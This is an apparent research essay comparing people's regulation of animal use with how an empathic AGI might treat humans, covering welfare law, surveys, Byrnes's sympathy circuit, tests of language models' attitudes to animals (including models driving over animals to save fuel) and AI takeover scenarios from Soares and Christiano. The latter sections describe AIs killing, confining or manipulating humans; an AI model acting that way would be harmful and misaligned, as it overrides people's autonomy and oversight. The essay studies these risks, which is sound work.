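These patterns suggest a simple model, meant only as an illustration. An agent accepts a change if *w* × *s* is greater than *c*. Here *s* is the suffering the change would avert, *c* is what the agent would give up, and *w* is a sympathy weight, which is how much the agent will give up to avert one unit of another being's suffering. The table uses invented numbers and a weight of 0.05.

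| Change | Suffering averted (*s*) | Value to the agent (*w* × *s*) | Cost (*c*) | Result | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | 100 | 5 | 2 | Accepted | Above 0.02 |
| Abolition | 400 | 20 | 50 | Rejected | Above 0.125 |
| Abolition with a substitute | 400 | 20 | 10 | Accepted | Above 0.025 |

This agent cares about suffering and pays to reduce it, but continues the use. It would stop if its sympathy rose to two and a half times its current level, or if a substitute brought the cost of stopping below 20.

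The hen's cage and the failure to limit chickens' growth both fit the model well. *Ford v Wiley* fits too, because Hawkins weighed the pain of dehorning against the farmer's gain. Farmers gained by replacing horses with tractors, so they would have switched even without sympathy for the horses.

Carbon dioxide stunning fits the model badly, because Britain kept it for more than two decades after official advisers objected, even though replacing it would cost very little. The model leaves out attention. People don't weigh suffering they never think about, and officials who do know about it can put off acting while nobody complains. The model also treats the agent as one person, but there are many slaughterhouses, and one that switches alone pays the whole cost.

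A single weight for all animals also leaves out likeness, so it can't explain why American law covers a laboratory dog but not a laboratory mouse. In South Korea, the weight for dogs seems to have risen while the weight for goats stayed the same.

The model also leaves out killing. Preventing a painless death averts no suffering, so this agent would give up nothing to do it. Germany, however, made its egg industry pay to prevent such deaths, because its law treats death as a harm. A second weight for deaths would fix this, but it would have to be close to zero to match most of the other laws.

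### Francione and Garner

Francione thinks reform entrenches the use of animals. In *Animal Welfare Regulation, “Happy Exploitation,” and Speciesism*, an essay on his Abolitionist Approach website, he says the reforms protect animals very little, take years to arrive and are hard to enforce. He calls an enriched cage at best a "tiny bit less torture" than a barren one. He also argues that most reforms would happen anyway because the industry gains from them.

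Francione's main practical worry is what campaigners tell the public. In the mid-2000s, several large American animal groups joined Peter Singer in a letter expressing "appreciation and support" for the animal welfare programme of the supermarket chain Whole Foods. The company used the letter for publicity. Francione thinks such praise reassures people who are starting to have doubts about eating animals, when campaigners could instead ask them to go vegan.

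He also objects on principle. He points out that nobody campaigns for more humane slavery, even though a slave would rather have a kinder owner, and he argues that campaigners who ask for more humane farming therefore apply a lower standard to animals. He does accept gradual progress for people whose basic rights are already secure, such as a campaign to let women in Saudi Arabia drive, but he would not campaign for a gentler way of stoning them.

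Robert Garner, a British political theorist, argued the other side in a book the two men published together, *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). Garner defends protectionism. He thinks the law can protect animals much better while they are still property. He points to Britain, where animals are property, as in the United States, but have had stronger protection. Most people are not ready to give up animal products, so in his view a movement that refuses reforms abandons the animals alive now. Reforms can also get people used to the idea that animals' interests limit what owners may do.

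In the model, reform can block abolition by removing some of the reason for it. Suppose a substitute cuts the cost of abolition from 50 to 18. An agent that has made no reforms gives up the use, because averting the suffering is worth 20 to it. An agent that has already made the reform has only 300 units of suffering left to avert, which are worth 15 to it. Abolition would save the 2 it spends on the reform, so the extra cost is 16. That is still more than 15, so the agent keeps the use.

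That result disappears if the reform also raises the agent's sympathy from 0.05 to 0.054. The order matters only when the substitute brings the cost to between 17 and 20. So Francione's argument works only if reform reduces people's sympathy or leaves it unchanged, while Garner's may need only a small increase.

### The abolitionist's dilemma

In *Animal Rights Unraveled*, Chiesa (2016) imagines a "Proposition X" that would greatly reduce the suffering of nine billion chickens a year, all of which would still be slaughtered. An abolitionist who supports it accepts a law that treats chickens as property, while one who opposes it leaves the chickens suffering for the sake of an abolition that may never come. He calls this the "abolitionist's dilemma", and he thinks abolitionists should resolve it by supporting reforms that work, even if that turns them into welfarists.

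Abolitionists usually avoid the choice by predicting that reforms will increase suffering in the long run. Chiesa replies that this is an empirical claim they have not supported. He puts the burden of proof on them, because it seems obvious that a hen with more room suffers less. He also suspects that they rely on the prediction because their real principle, that owning any animal is wrong, would strike most pet owners as eccentric.

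The dilemma is a problem for anyone who opposes reforms only because they might backfire. Francione can accept the second option, and more or less does. He says he would no more support a welfare campaign than a campaign for gentler torture, even though he agrees that less suffering is better. Chiesa finds this callous, but that is a moral objection and doesn't show that Francione contradicts himself. It is also consistent to oppose a law on principle and predict that it will fail.

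Chiesa's own evidence is weak. He relies on Tonsor and Olynk's study of press coverage and meat demand, which can't show the effects of welfare laws. He also argues that cultivated meat might end farming soon enough to make any long-term harm from reform unimportant. In 2016, the start-up he describes, now called Upside Foods, planned to be selling sausages and meatballs within five years, but cultivated meat has still hardly reached shops.

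### Would meat eaters ban slaughterhouses?

Some surveys suggest that the public is much closer to supporting abolition than its shopping implies. For *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017), the Sentience Institute, an American research group, questioned 1,094 adults. Among those with an opinion, 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. Counting people who answered "don't know", the figures were 43% and 30%. In two later rounds, 45% and 49% supported closing slaughterhouses. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) also found that 74.6% of people in the 2021 round felt uncomfortable with the industry.

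Only about 1% of Americans seem to be vegetarian, so these answers need explaining. In the 2017 survey, 97% also agreed that eating meat is a personal choice, which a ban would take away. Two agricultural economists, Norwood and Murray, repeated the slaughterhouse question in 2018 and again found 47% support. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said no, and leaving them out cut support to 34%.

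In *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* (2022), the think tank Rethink Priorities argues that repeating a question shows only that people answer it consistently, not that they would vote for the policy. It described a proposed ban to 700 Americans and gave them an argument on each side. Support was 20.4%, or 7.9% among those it also asked to explain their answer. In a second survey, of 2,698 people, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it.

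These lower figures are probably closer to how people would vote after a public debate, but they depend on the arguments used. The argument for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, and the arguments against it included the claim that current practices are humane. This gave people who object to suffering but not to killing little reason to choose the ban. There seem to be many such people. Sentient Media reports a survey by Faunalytics, a research group, in which 84% of Americans found grinding male chicks alive unacceptable and 79% objected to chickens that grow too fast to walk properly.

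Rethink Priorities suggests that people who say they would ban slaughterhouses may only be signalling that they think something is badly wrong there. If so, the surveys show a lot of support for further regulation and much less for abolition.

### What news of reform does to attitudes

Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, tested part of the dispute directly. They randomly assigned 1,520 Americans to read a short article about traffic jams, battery cages, or companies' cage-free promises. Everyone then rated their opposition to animal farming and their support for further welfare reforms on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the other two groups' averages were than the traffic group's.

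| | Read about cage-free promises | Read about battery cages |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to animal farming | 0.14 (not statistically significant) | 0.23 |
| Support for further welfare reforms | 0.19 | 0.25 |

In the experiment, people who read about the cage-free promises were less likely than the traffic readers to believe that farmers treat animals well, whereas Francione's worry implies that news of reforms should reassure people. They also became more optimistic that factory farming could end. But neither article clearly changed how much meat, milk or eggs people planned to eat.

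These are small effects of a single article that people had read only minutes earlier. Francione worries about years of labels, awards and advertising, which a short experiment can't test. A study of sales in San Francisco and Oakland, cited by Harris and colleagues, fits his view better. It found that news coverage of California's first cage law probably increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs, so at least some shoppers apparently responded by buying different eggs.

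News of substitutes may also weaken opposition to animal farming. *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) reports that people who read about products such as cultivated meat opposed animal farming less than those who read about simpler plant-based foods. Perhaps they expected technology to solve the problem without their help. In the model's terms, a substitute could lower both people's sympathy and the cost of abolition.

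### A resting point or a stage?

Regulation often leads to more regulation, and this is the best-supported part of Garner's case. The EU banned barren cages and is now considering a ban on enriched ones, and in the experiment both articles about hens increased support for further reforms.

There is much less evidence that regulation leads to abolition. Britain licensed its mink farms before it banned them, and American laboratories worked under welfare rules before the government stopped funding invasive research on chimpanzees. But welfare rules have covered hens, pigs and monkeys for just as long, and farmers and scientists still use them. The uses that ended were mostly ones that few people still depended on or for which a substitute had become cheap. Francione's claim that reform prevents abolition has no better support, since nothing suggests those uses would have ended sooner without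 the rules.

Regulation therefore seems unlikely to lead to abolition when most people value a use of animals and can't easily replace it, though the standards can keep rising. The best evidence against this would be a country that tightened its rules for decades and then banned a food that most of its people still ate and had no good substitute for, but none of the nine cases includes one.

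## How humanlike social instincts could produce limited compassion

In the simple model of sympathy and cost, an agent's sympathy weight is fixed, but people's sympathy changes with what they notice and who is suffering. Steven Byrnes has proposed a brain mechanism that would cause these changes. If he is right, an AGI with the same mechanism could care about suffering and still overlook much of it.

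### The compassion and spite circuit

Byrnes treats the brain's innate drives as a reward function. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces the rewards behind both compassion and spite. It would work roughly like this:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). The brain also learns to switch it on for people who are absent, just as someone can fear a spider she has only heard about.
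2. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns a person's attention away from her own bodily feelings. Any feeling she represents at that moment is therefore probably one she associates with the other person.
3. Another signal marks the other person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pain feels bad, while an enemy's pain feels good.
4. Her physical arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to her, strengthens or weakens the reaction. Her boss's displeasure may affect her more than her neighbour's.

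A rough formula, which simplifies the account and is not Byrnes's own, is

reward = *g* × *f* × *a* × *p*

Here *g* is 1 if the "conspecific" signal is on and 0 if it is off, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is arousal, and *p* is how pleased or distressed the other person seems. If a friend (*f* = 1) seems to be in pain (*p* = −10) and arousal is 0.5, the reward is −5. Together, *g*, *f* and *a* act as the sympathy weight, which can now change from moment to moment.

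In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four reward streams.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them happy, not suffering | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them suffering, not happy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

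On this account, the same circuit also produces Approval Reward, because it reacts strongly to eye contact, and someone who is looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you.

The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly indirect. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learning, but he calls his specific social instincts "much more new and speculative", and he doesn't know which neurons mark friends and enemies. He cites an experiment in which rats released trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. This fits the circuit, but he concedes that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The account also fits much of everyday experience, but this is weaker evidence because Byrnes developed the account partly to explain that experience.

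### Five ways sympathy fails

Byrnes lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to suffering. He is writing about human suffering, and one of his examples is indifference to slaves. The animal examples in the table are not his.

| Failure | Effect in the formula | Possible animal example |
|---|---|---|
| Not attending | The circuit never starts | Shoppers who never see inside a slaughterhouse, where some states also restrict filming |
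| Not seeing a person-like being | *g* is 0 | A cook who drops a live crab into boiling water |
| Seeing an enemy | *f* is negative | A householder who sets traps for mice |
| Seeing someone unimportant | *a* is close to 0 | A farmer who finds one dead broiler among 15,000 |
| Believing the sufferer is doing well | *p* is too high | A shopper who assumes that "stunning" a pig is painless |

The second failure could help explain why people feel less empathy for more distant relatives of humans. Byrnes notes that people can also feel sympathy for a teddy bear, so the signal seems to depend more on appearance than on the ability to suffer. The second failure can't so easily explain why people treat dogs and pigs differently, because pigs have faces and voices too. The fourth failure is a better candidate there, because most people have never had a pig matter to them.

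Enmity explains the least about farming. Farmers rarely hate their hens, and those who did would be unlikely to campaign for better barns.

Many people also accept animal use without any of the five failures. Britain's Animal Welfare Committee knew how pigs suffer in carbon dioxide and still accepted the use of animals. Its members presumably felt sympathy for the pigs, but other considerations outweighed it. Limited compassion can therefore result from weighing sympathy against other considerations, as well as from a failure to feel it.

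A painless killing may not trigger Sympathy Reward. The circuit responds to how another being seems to feel, and a hen that dies instantly shows no distress. Even someone whose circuit had none of the five failures could therefore object to a barren cage but accept a quick death, a position close to Bentham's and to most welfare laws. They might still feel sorry for the hen by imagining the pleasant year she has lost, but that takes more effort than noticing that a hen is in pain.

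Byrnes describes a related bias in sympathy towards people, though he does not discuss painless killing. Sympathy Reward favours good feelings over what a person wants, so it gives someone a reason to put an unhappy friend into a machine that simulates a pleasant life, even if the friend has refused. Byrnes thinks people usually resist this because Approval Reward pushes the other way.

### Why sympathy rewards looking away

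Someone who finds another's pain unpleasant to watch can feel better by relieving the pain or by no longer noticing it. Suppose a film of pigs being gassed with carbon dioxide causes a shopper 10 units of discomfort. Giving up pork would end that discomfort but cause 6 units of its own, while switching off the film would end it and cause only 1. A system that learns from reward would learn to switch off the film.

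More sympathy does not solve this problem, because even if the film caused her 20 units of discomfort, switching it off would still be easier. Byrnes suspects that very strong distress makes people more inclined to shut the sufferer out, because helping can seem hopeless.

A person can use any of the five failures to avoid feeling compassion, by looking away or by persuading herself that the animal is a mere machine, a pest, too minor to worry about, or perfectly content. A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts, *Against empathy-by-default*, adds that ignoring someone's feelings has almost no consequences if that someone has no power. An employee who ignores her boss's mood may get into trouble, but a farmer who ignores a hen's fear probably won't.

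Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking at someone in distress. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, since people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. He thinks people constantly imagine how they look to others, at a guess thousands of times a day. He also mentions love, and anxiety, which can force a person's attention back to the one in distress.

Approval Reward helps animals only if the people whose approval matters care about animals. In 1891, a Scottish farmer whose neighbours all sawed the horns off their cattle had little disapproval to fear for doing the same, whereas an English farmer might have had a good deal. A dog that greets its owner at the door may supply some approval itself, but hardly any farmers seek approval from their hens.

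The desire for approval can also discourage people from getting involved. Observers often blame people who work on a problem without fully solving it, even if they reduce it. Byrnes suggests that people judge how sympathetic someone is by watching her with a sufferer, so they have nothing to judge when someone stays away. For example, a supermarket that advertises roomier cages could attract more criticism than one that never mentions hens.

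### Does empathy arise by default?

Byrnes thinks designers would have to build these rewards into an AGI. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a basic form of empathy arises automatically from the way mammals learn. Byrnes quotes his argument at length and rejects it.

Millidge argues that because no animal can experience every situation in advance, its brain has to learn a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. The brain's representations of "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" are similar, so if the reward model generalises smoothly, it will rate your injury as somewhat bad too. Millidge thinks evolution can extend this basic empathy but often restricts it, for example by excluding rivals.

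Byrnes replies that brains readily simulate other people's feelings, but that this doesn't make people care about them, since a torturer can do it too. He compares empathy learned by association to a child who loves tofu and may expect to love feta because it looks similar, until she takes a bite. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the feeling disappears once the learning algorithm registers that other people's hugs bring no reward. On this view, lasting empathy requires a dedicated mechanism that stops the correction.

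One commenter suggested that the right surroundings might be enough to produce compassion. If young animals depend on each other to survive, another's well-being does predict their own, so compassion would not be a mistake. Byrnes answered that people drop plenty of childhood habits once their circumstances change. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but started without hesitation when he was old enough.

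Millidge and Byrnes disagree about whether experience corrects the overlap between the brain's representations of two beings. Byrnes has the better argument in the case of a brain-like AGI, which would keep learning from its own rewards that a human's pain does not hurt it. But neither mechanism responds directly to how much the other being can suffer, which matters for animals. Millidge's empathy depends on how similar the two representations are, and Byrnes's depends on whether the other being seems person-like.

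### What language models have learned about animals

Today's large language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and developers then train them to give useful answers. They do not contain Byrnes's circuit and are poor models of a brain-like AGI, but researchers can use them to see whether a machine picks up people's attitudes to animals from human writing.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that express speciesism, or discrimination based on species. A typical statement praises the softness of a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%), which resembles the pattern of European law. The 34% does not measure error, since anyone who thinks leather is acceptable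 would give the same answer about the jacket.

Seven models also took three psychological tests that other researchers had given to Americans:

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Speciesism scale, from 1 (weakest) to 7 | About 3.6 on average | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Which of two sinking boats to save | Adults favoured humans over dogs and pigs, children much less so | Nearly always saved one human, even over 100 animals |
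| Whether a human or a chimpanzee gets the only medicine | Favoured the human, whatever their mental abilities | No preference at equal ability, and five of seven favoured a more able chimpanzee |

The models may give more weight to mental ability than people do, and rate humans as having more of it than dogs. They may also have been trained on text that included these tests, and learned which answers sound enlightened.

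The clearest difference between species came from an experiment in which Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four older models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. For pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with the phrase 59% of the time on average, though Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they objected or refused 95% of the time. They offered justifications for violence in 19.4% of the answers about farmed animals and 0.6% of the others. Neither kinship to humans nor the capacity for pain separates pigs from dogs, so the models had probably absorbed a Western custom about which animals are food.

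Newer tests measure what models do. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or steer around it, which usually used two extra units. One version of the instructions included a statement that the model's "morality" would count towards its score, without mentioning animals. The other version left that statement out. The table shows, for each of five models, the share of encounters in which it drove over the animal.

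| Model | With the line about morality | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Some models also drove over more animals when steering around them used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of the animals when avoiding them used one unit of fuel, and 38.7% when it used eight.

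All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. This apparent reversal of the 2025 result doesn't necessarily contradict it, because the wild animals were opossums and boars, not pets. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were worth money to the farmer.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to book outings for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Random booking would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model did so 64.7% of the time, and the worst about 19%. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the customer's request, so a human travel agent might have booked it too. The experiment had no human comparison.

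The differences between outings are more informative. Models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. They generally did better on activities where animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion. This is modest evidence because there were only 13 scenarios, but it fits the idea that models learn from human writing which uses of animals are controversial.

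*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports, from experiments on one small model, that training a model to be helpful can weaken the compassion for animals it learned in earlier training.

We can learn much less about motives from these experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly every animal with the line about morality and none without it, whereas sympathy in Byrnes's sense would respond to the animals, which were the same in both versions. This makes a stable concern for animals unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the model had no concern for them, since people's behaviour also depends on what their instructions emphasise. In the version with the line, models tended to reason from what a "moral agent" would do. That sounds more like a wish for approval than like sympathy, but a model can produce such a sentence without either kind of reward. The fuel was also part of a game, and no model gave up anything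 we have reason to think it wanted.

The tests suggest that a machine can learn people's ranking of animals from writing, without having the drives that helped produce that ranking. A brain-like AGI that learned from the same writing might pick up the ranking too, whatever social drives its designers gave it.

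## Would an empathic, self-interested AGI regulate its use of humans?

People who feel sorry for animals have mostly regulated the use of animals instead of ending it. The argument that an AGI would treat humans the same way has four premises:

1. The AGI has humanlike sympathy. Human suffering bothers it, and it will give something up to reduce it.
2. It has interests of its own, and using humans would serve some of them.
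3. It has as much power over humans as humans have over farm animals.
4. Agents with this mix of sympathy, interests and power usually regulate such uses and keep them.

If all four premises are true, the AGI would probably regulate its use of humans too. But the evidence for premise 4 comes only from humans, since nobody has seen any other powerful, sympathetic agent make this choice.

The premise about sympathy is also uncertain. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that nobody has yet worked out what code would give an AGI good motives towards others. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares points out in *Niceness is unnatural* that humans benefit from really caring about each other because people can often detect pretence. An AGI whose motives nobody can read might not face the same pressure to care. If designers fail to give it sympathy, it will probably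 be indifferent to humans, which would be worse for people than regulated use.

Each of the main objections attacks a particular premise.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Humans may be of no use to an AGI | 2, that using humans would serve its interests |
| Care may cost a rich AGI almost nothing | 4, because people regulated uses that they would have missed |
| Humans can speak, bargain and object | 3, that humans would be as powerless as farm animals |
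| Humans may seem person-like to a mind modelled on theirs | 4, because people treat each other better than they treat hens |
| Designers could aim the AGI's sympathy at humans | 1, because it would care more about humans than people do about animals |

### What the rules would mean for people

Suppose an AGI keeps 10,000 people to study how human memory works. It dislikes seeing them suffer, so it adopts the rules people wrote for animals.

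| Rule for animals | The same rule for people |
|---|---|
| Housing standard | Everyone gets a minimum amount of floor, a bed and something to do, but nobody may leave. Scaled up by weight from a 2-kilogram hen to a 70-kilogram person, the EU's enriched cage would be about 2.6 square metres. |
| Harm-benefit test | Before each experiment, a committee of AGIs weighs the expected harm to the people against the knowledge it may produce. The AGI that wants the knowledge makes the first estimate of both. |
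| Humane endpoint | If a person loses 20% of her body weight, the AGI must treat her, take her out of the experiment or kill her. It does not have to ask which she prefers. |
| Permitted painless killing | When the study no longer needs a healthy person, the AGI may kill her in her sleep without giving a reason. |

A generous AGI might give its human captives large flats, good doctors and interesting company, and some of them might suffer less than they would have in freedom. But it would still decide where they lived, whether they had children and when they died.

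*AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to debate whether an AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. The vote leaned towards "no". One participant, Federica Monte, said that farm animals live so badly now that "going well" might only mean slightly less cramped cages. She also asked whether things would have gone well if an AGI ended factory farming but took away people's autonomy. An AGI that judged its treatment of people mainly by how much they suffered could answer yes.

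### Humans may be of no use

An AGI that can build a machine for every job does not need people as workers or test subjects. This removes its motive to exploit them, but it also removes a reason to keep them alive. Similarly, American farmers bred far fewer horses once they had tractors.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for living things would kill everyone, because it could use the energy in plants, animals and the sun, and because surviving humans might build a rival AI. He answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that people can't yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful than a cow. Cultivated meat could change that. Horses that are no longer useful survive because some people like having them around. Soares agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them, but he thinks nobody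 knows how to build one.

Humans might stay useful in unexpected ways, though. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more intelligent than any human, might judge people. He suggests that it might lack a human body's experiences and so value people's ability to fall in love, have their hearts broken or enjoy a meal.

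Van Belle means this mostly as encouragement, but he also notes that some people value pigs mainly for their flavour and rhinoceroses for their horns. An ASI that found heartbreak fascinating might cause more of it. A powerful agent that finds someone useful has a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason not to let them go.

### Slight care and survival

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that an AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to spare them. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain or lose, even a tiny preference for people to live or die would determine whether the AI spared them. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, and humanity spends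 far more than that on things like preserving the environment and avoiding the deaths of strangers.

Christiano nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could matter a lot. Weak AIs might also kill people to win control, and some AIs might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but later lowered the estimate.

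Soares replied that his post was about an AI that did not care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build improved copies rather than keep the originals. He compared this with people who preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

The two also argued about this in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano wrote that people care, a little, about what cows themselves want, and kill them only when doing so meaningfully helps with some other goal. Soares doubted that people's kindness is so respectful. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano answered that most people would ask the creatures they were trying to help,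 and would stop if the creatures hated the idea. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep humans alive but warp them.

Christiano has the stronger argument about resources. If sparing humanity takes a billionth of an AI's resources, we would need a confident theory of AI motives to rule out that much care. But his argument is about survival, and the animal cases show that a species can survive while people use its members. Cattle are in no danger of extinction, yet farmers slaughter most of them long before old age. Christiano himself says that people kill cows when it helps with another goal, and that describes the whole beef industry.

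What the AGI cares about also matters. Christiano has in mind respect for what weaker agents want. An AGI with only Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would dislike people's pain, but it could prevent all of it by killing everyone instantly. A little respect for people's wishes could therefore protect humanity where a strong dislike of their suffering might not.

### Would wealth make an AGI generous?

A rich AGI might also give up using humans because it would hardly notice the loss. People's record with animals is discouraging, since they could afford to end factory farming but have not. They can put off even a cheap reform, such as replacing carbon dioxide in British pig slaughter, for decades.

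However, people keep eating meat partly because they enjoy it and think the substitutes are worse. An AGI might be able to make a perfect substitute for anything it wanted from humans. It could then let humans go without the loss that most people expect from going vegan. The AGI's wealth would help humans mainly if the AGI spent it on finding substitutes.

Competition could cancel this advantage. An AGI that refused to use humans might fall behind rivals that kept using them, just as a slaughterhouse might if it were the only one to give up carbon dioxide stunning. Each AGI could then be rich and still feel unable to stop using humans.

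### Humans can speak, bargain and object

Unlike farm animals, people can say where they hurt, explain what they want and argue that a rule is unjust. They can also strike, sabotage machines and make deals.

*Social drives 1* lists not attending to the sufferer as one way sympathy fails, and speech would make human suffering harder for an AGI to overlook. But speech alone doesn't give people power. Enslaved people could talk, plead and rebel, and slavery still lasted for centuries. Their testimony helped end it, an advantage farm animals lack, but it worked by persuading other people, some of whom had votes or commanded armies.

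Bargaining also requires having something to offer. Soares expects a capable enough AI to stop trading with humans once it can turn the matter they are made of into a better trading partner. People would have the most to offer while an AGI still relied on them to run power stations and make computer chips. They would need a way to hold it to its promises once it no longer depended on them.

An AGI could also weaken people's objections without addressing them. In the forum debate, Monte warned that AI might help farmers breed animals that show less distress but still suffer. An AGI could try the same with people, or persuade them that they are content. Their testimony would then be much weaker evidence that the AGI was treating them well.

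### Would humans count as persons?

An AGI with the innate person detectors that Byrnes describes might respond strongly to human faces and voices. It would also have learned from human writing, most of which takes for granted that people matter.

If such an AGI saw humans as its own kind, the treatment of hens would be the wrong comparison. People generally protect newborn babies and adults with advanced dementia, whose ability to plan may be no greater than some animals', and no country farms them. This is a serious problem for premise 4, because it suggests that the same sympathetic agents treat those they see as their own kind very differently.

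The AGI might not see humans this way. It might find other AGIs more person-like, since they would think at its speed and share its concerns. Bollard (2023) guesses in *What Could AI Mean for Animals?* that people would treat sentient AIs well if they seemed human, such as digital copies of friends, and badly if they seemed more like animals, such as background programs on a server. An AGI could divide humans similarly, befriending the few who talk to it and knowing the rest only as entries in a database.

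Van Belle proposes eight principles that a sentient ASI might hold and rates his confidence in each. He says no empirical evidence supports them.

| Principle | What the ASI would believe or do | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | Treat weaker beings well, hoping that its own stronger successor will do the same for it | High |
| Increasing morality | Become more moral as it becomes more sentient | Low |
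| Increasing moral acuity | Draw finer moral distinctions, for instance between good and bad individuals | High |
| Increasing diversity | Differ from other ASIs more than people differ from each other, for better and worse | High |
| Insurance | Preserve other species in case they have qualities it cannot replace | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that may be sentient, even without proof | High |
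| Care for family | Favour its parents or offspring, which could include its makers | Low |
| Gradualism | Give less sentient species fewer rights and resources | High |

Several of the principles Van Belle holds with high confidence together come close to welfarism. An ASI that followed precaution, insurance and gradualism would avoid causing needless suffering, keep the human species going, and put its own needs first. British law already combines precaution with gradualism. The Sentience Act of 2022, which Van Belle cites as an example of precaution, recognises lobsters as sentient but does not ban cooks from boiling them alive.

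"Recurprocity" would help humans most, but his high confidence in it is hard to justify. Treating humans well helps an ASI only if its successor notices and chooses to follow the example. People are in the same position now. Some expect to build a more powerful successor, but few seem to have changed how they treat chickens as a result.

He may be right to have little confidence that greater minds are kinder. Elif Özdemir, another participant in the forum debate, thought that humanity already looks like an unaligned superintelligence to animals. She argued that people became far more capable over thousands of years and used much of that ability to override animals' basic interests for small benefits.

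### Aiming the sympathy at humans

People can try to choose an AGI's motives, whereas hens had no influence over how human motives developed. In a brain-like AGI, the detectors that determine who counts as a person would be software. Designers could write them to respond to humans as strongly as a parent responds to a child.

This objection weakens the analogy most if the designers succeed, because human sympathy did not evolve to target chickens. But the detectors would have to be accurate. An AGI that also felt sympathy for dolls or cartoon characters might divert concern to them, and one that responded only to visible faces might ignore people it never saw.

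Directing empathy at the right beings also doesn't determine what form the care takes. Many owners who love their dogs still have them neutered, and have them put down when they are old and ill. An AGI with intense sympathy for humans might manage their lives just as closely, and it would have less reason than an indifferent one to leave them alone.

Several people in the forum debate worried that an AGI might "lock in" today's values permanently. This could protect humans if designers got those values right. But if they locked in a rule that merely limited suffering, people might never see gradual improvements like those hens got when the EU replaced barren cages with enriched ones.

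### The sympathy model with humans in it

In the simple model of sympathy and cost, an agent gives up a use if its score, *w* × *s* / *c*, is above 1. Here *w* is the agent's sympathy, *s* is the suffering it would avert and *c* is what it would lose. The table starts from the invented numbers for animals and changes them to fit humans.

| Situation | *w* | *s* | *c* | Score | Does the use end? |
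|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As with animals | 0.05 | 400 | 50 | 0.4 | No |
| Humans resist or bargain, so using them pays less | 0.05 | 400 | 30 | 0.67 | No |
| Humans suffer twice as much because they understand their situation | 0.05 | 800 | 50 | 0.8 | No |
| Humans seem person-like, or designers aim the sympathy at them | 0.25 | 400 | 50 | 2 | Yes |
| Machines do almost everything humans could do | 0.05 | 400 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes |
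| The AGI makes captivity almost painless | 0.05 | 4 | 50 | 0.004 | No |
| Machines replace humans and captivity is almost painless | 0.05 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |

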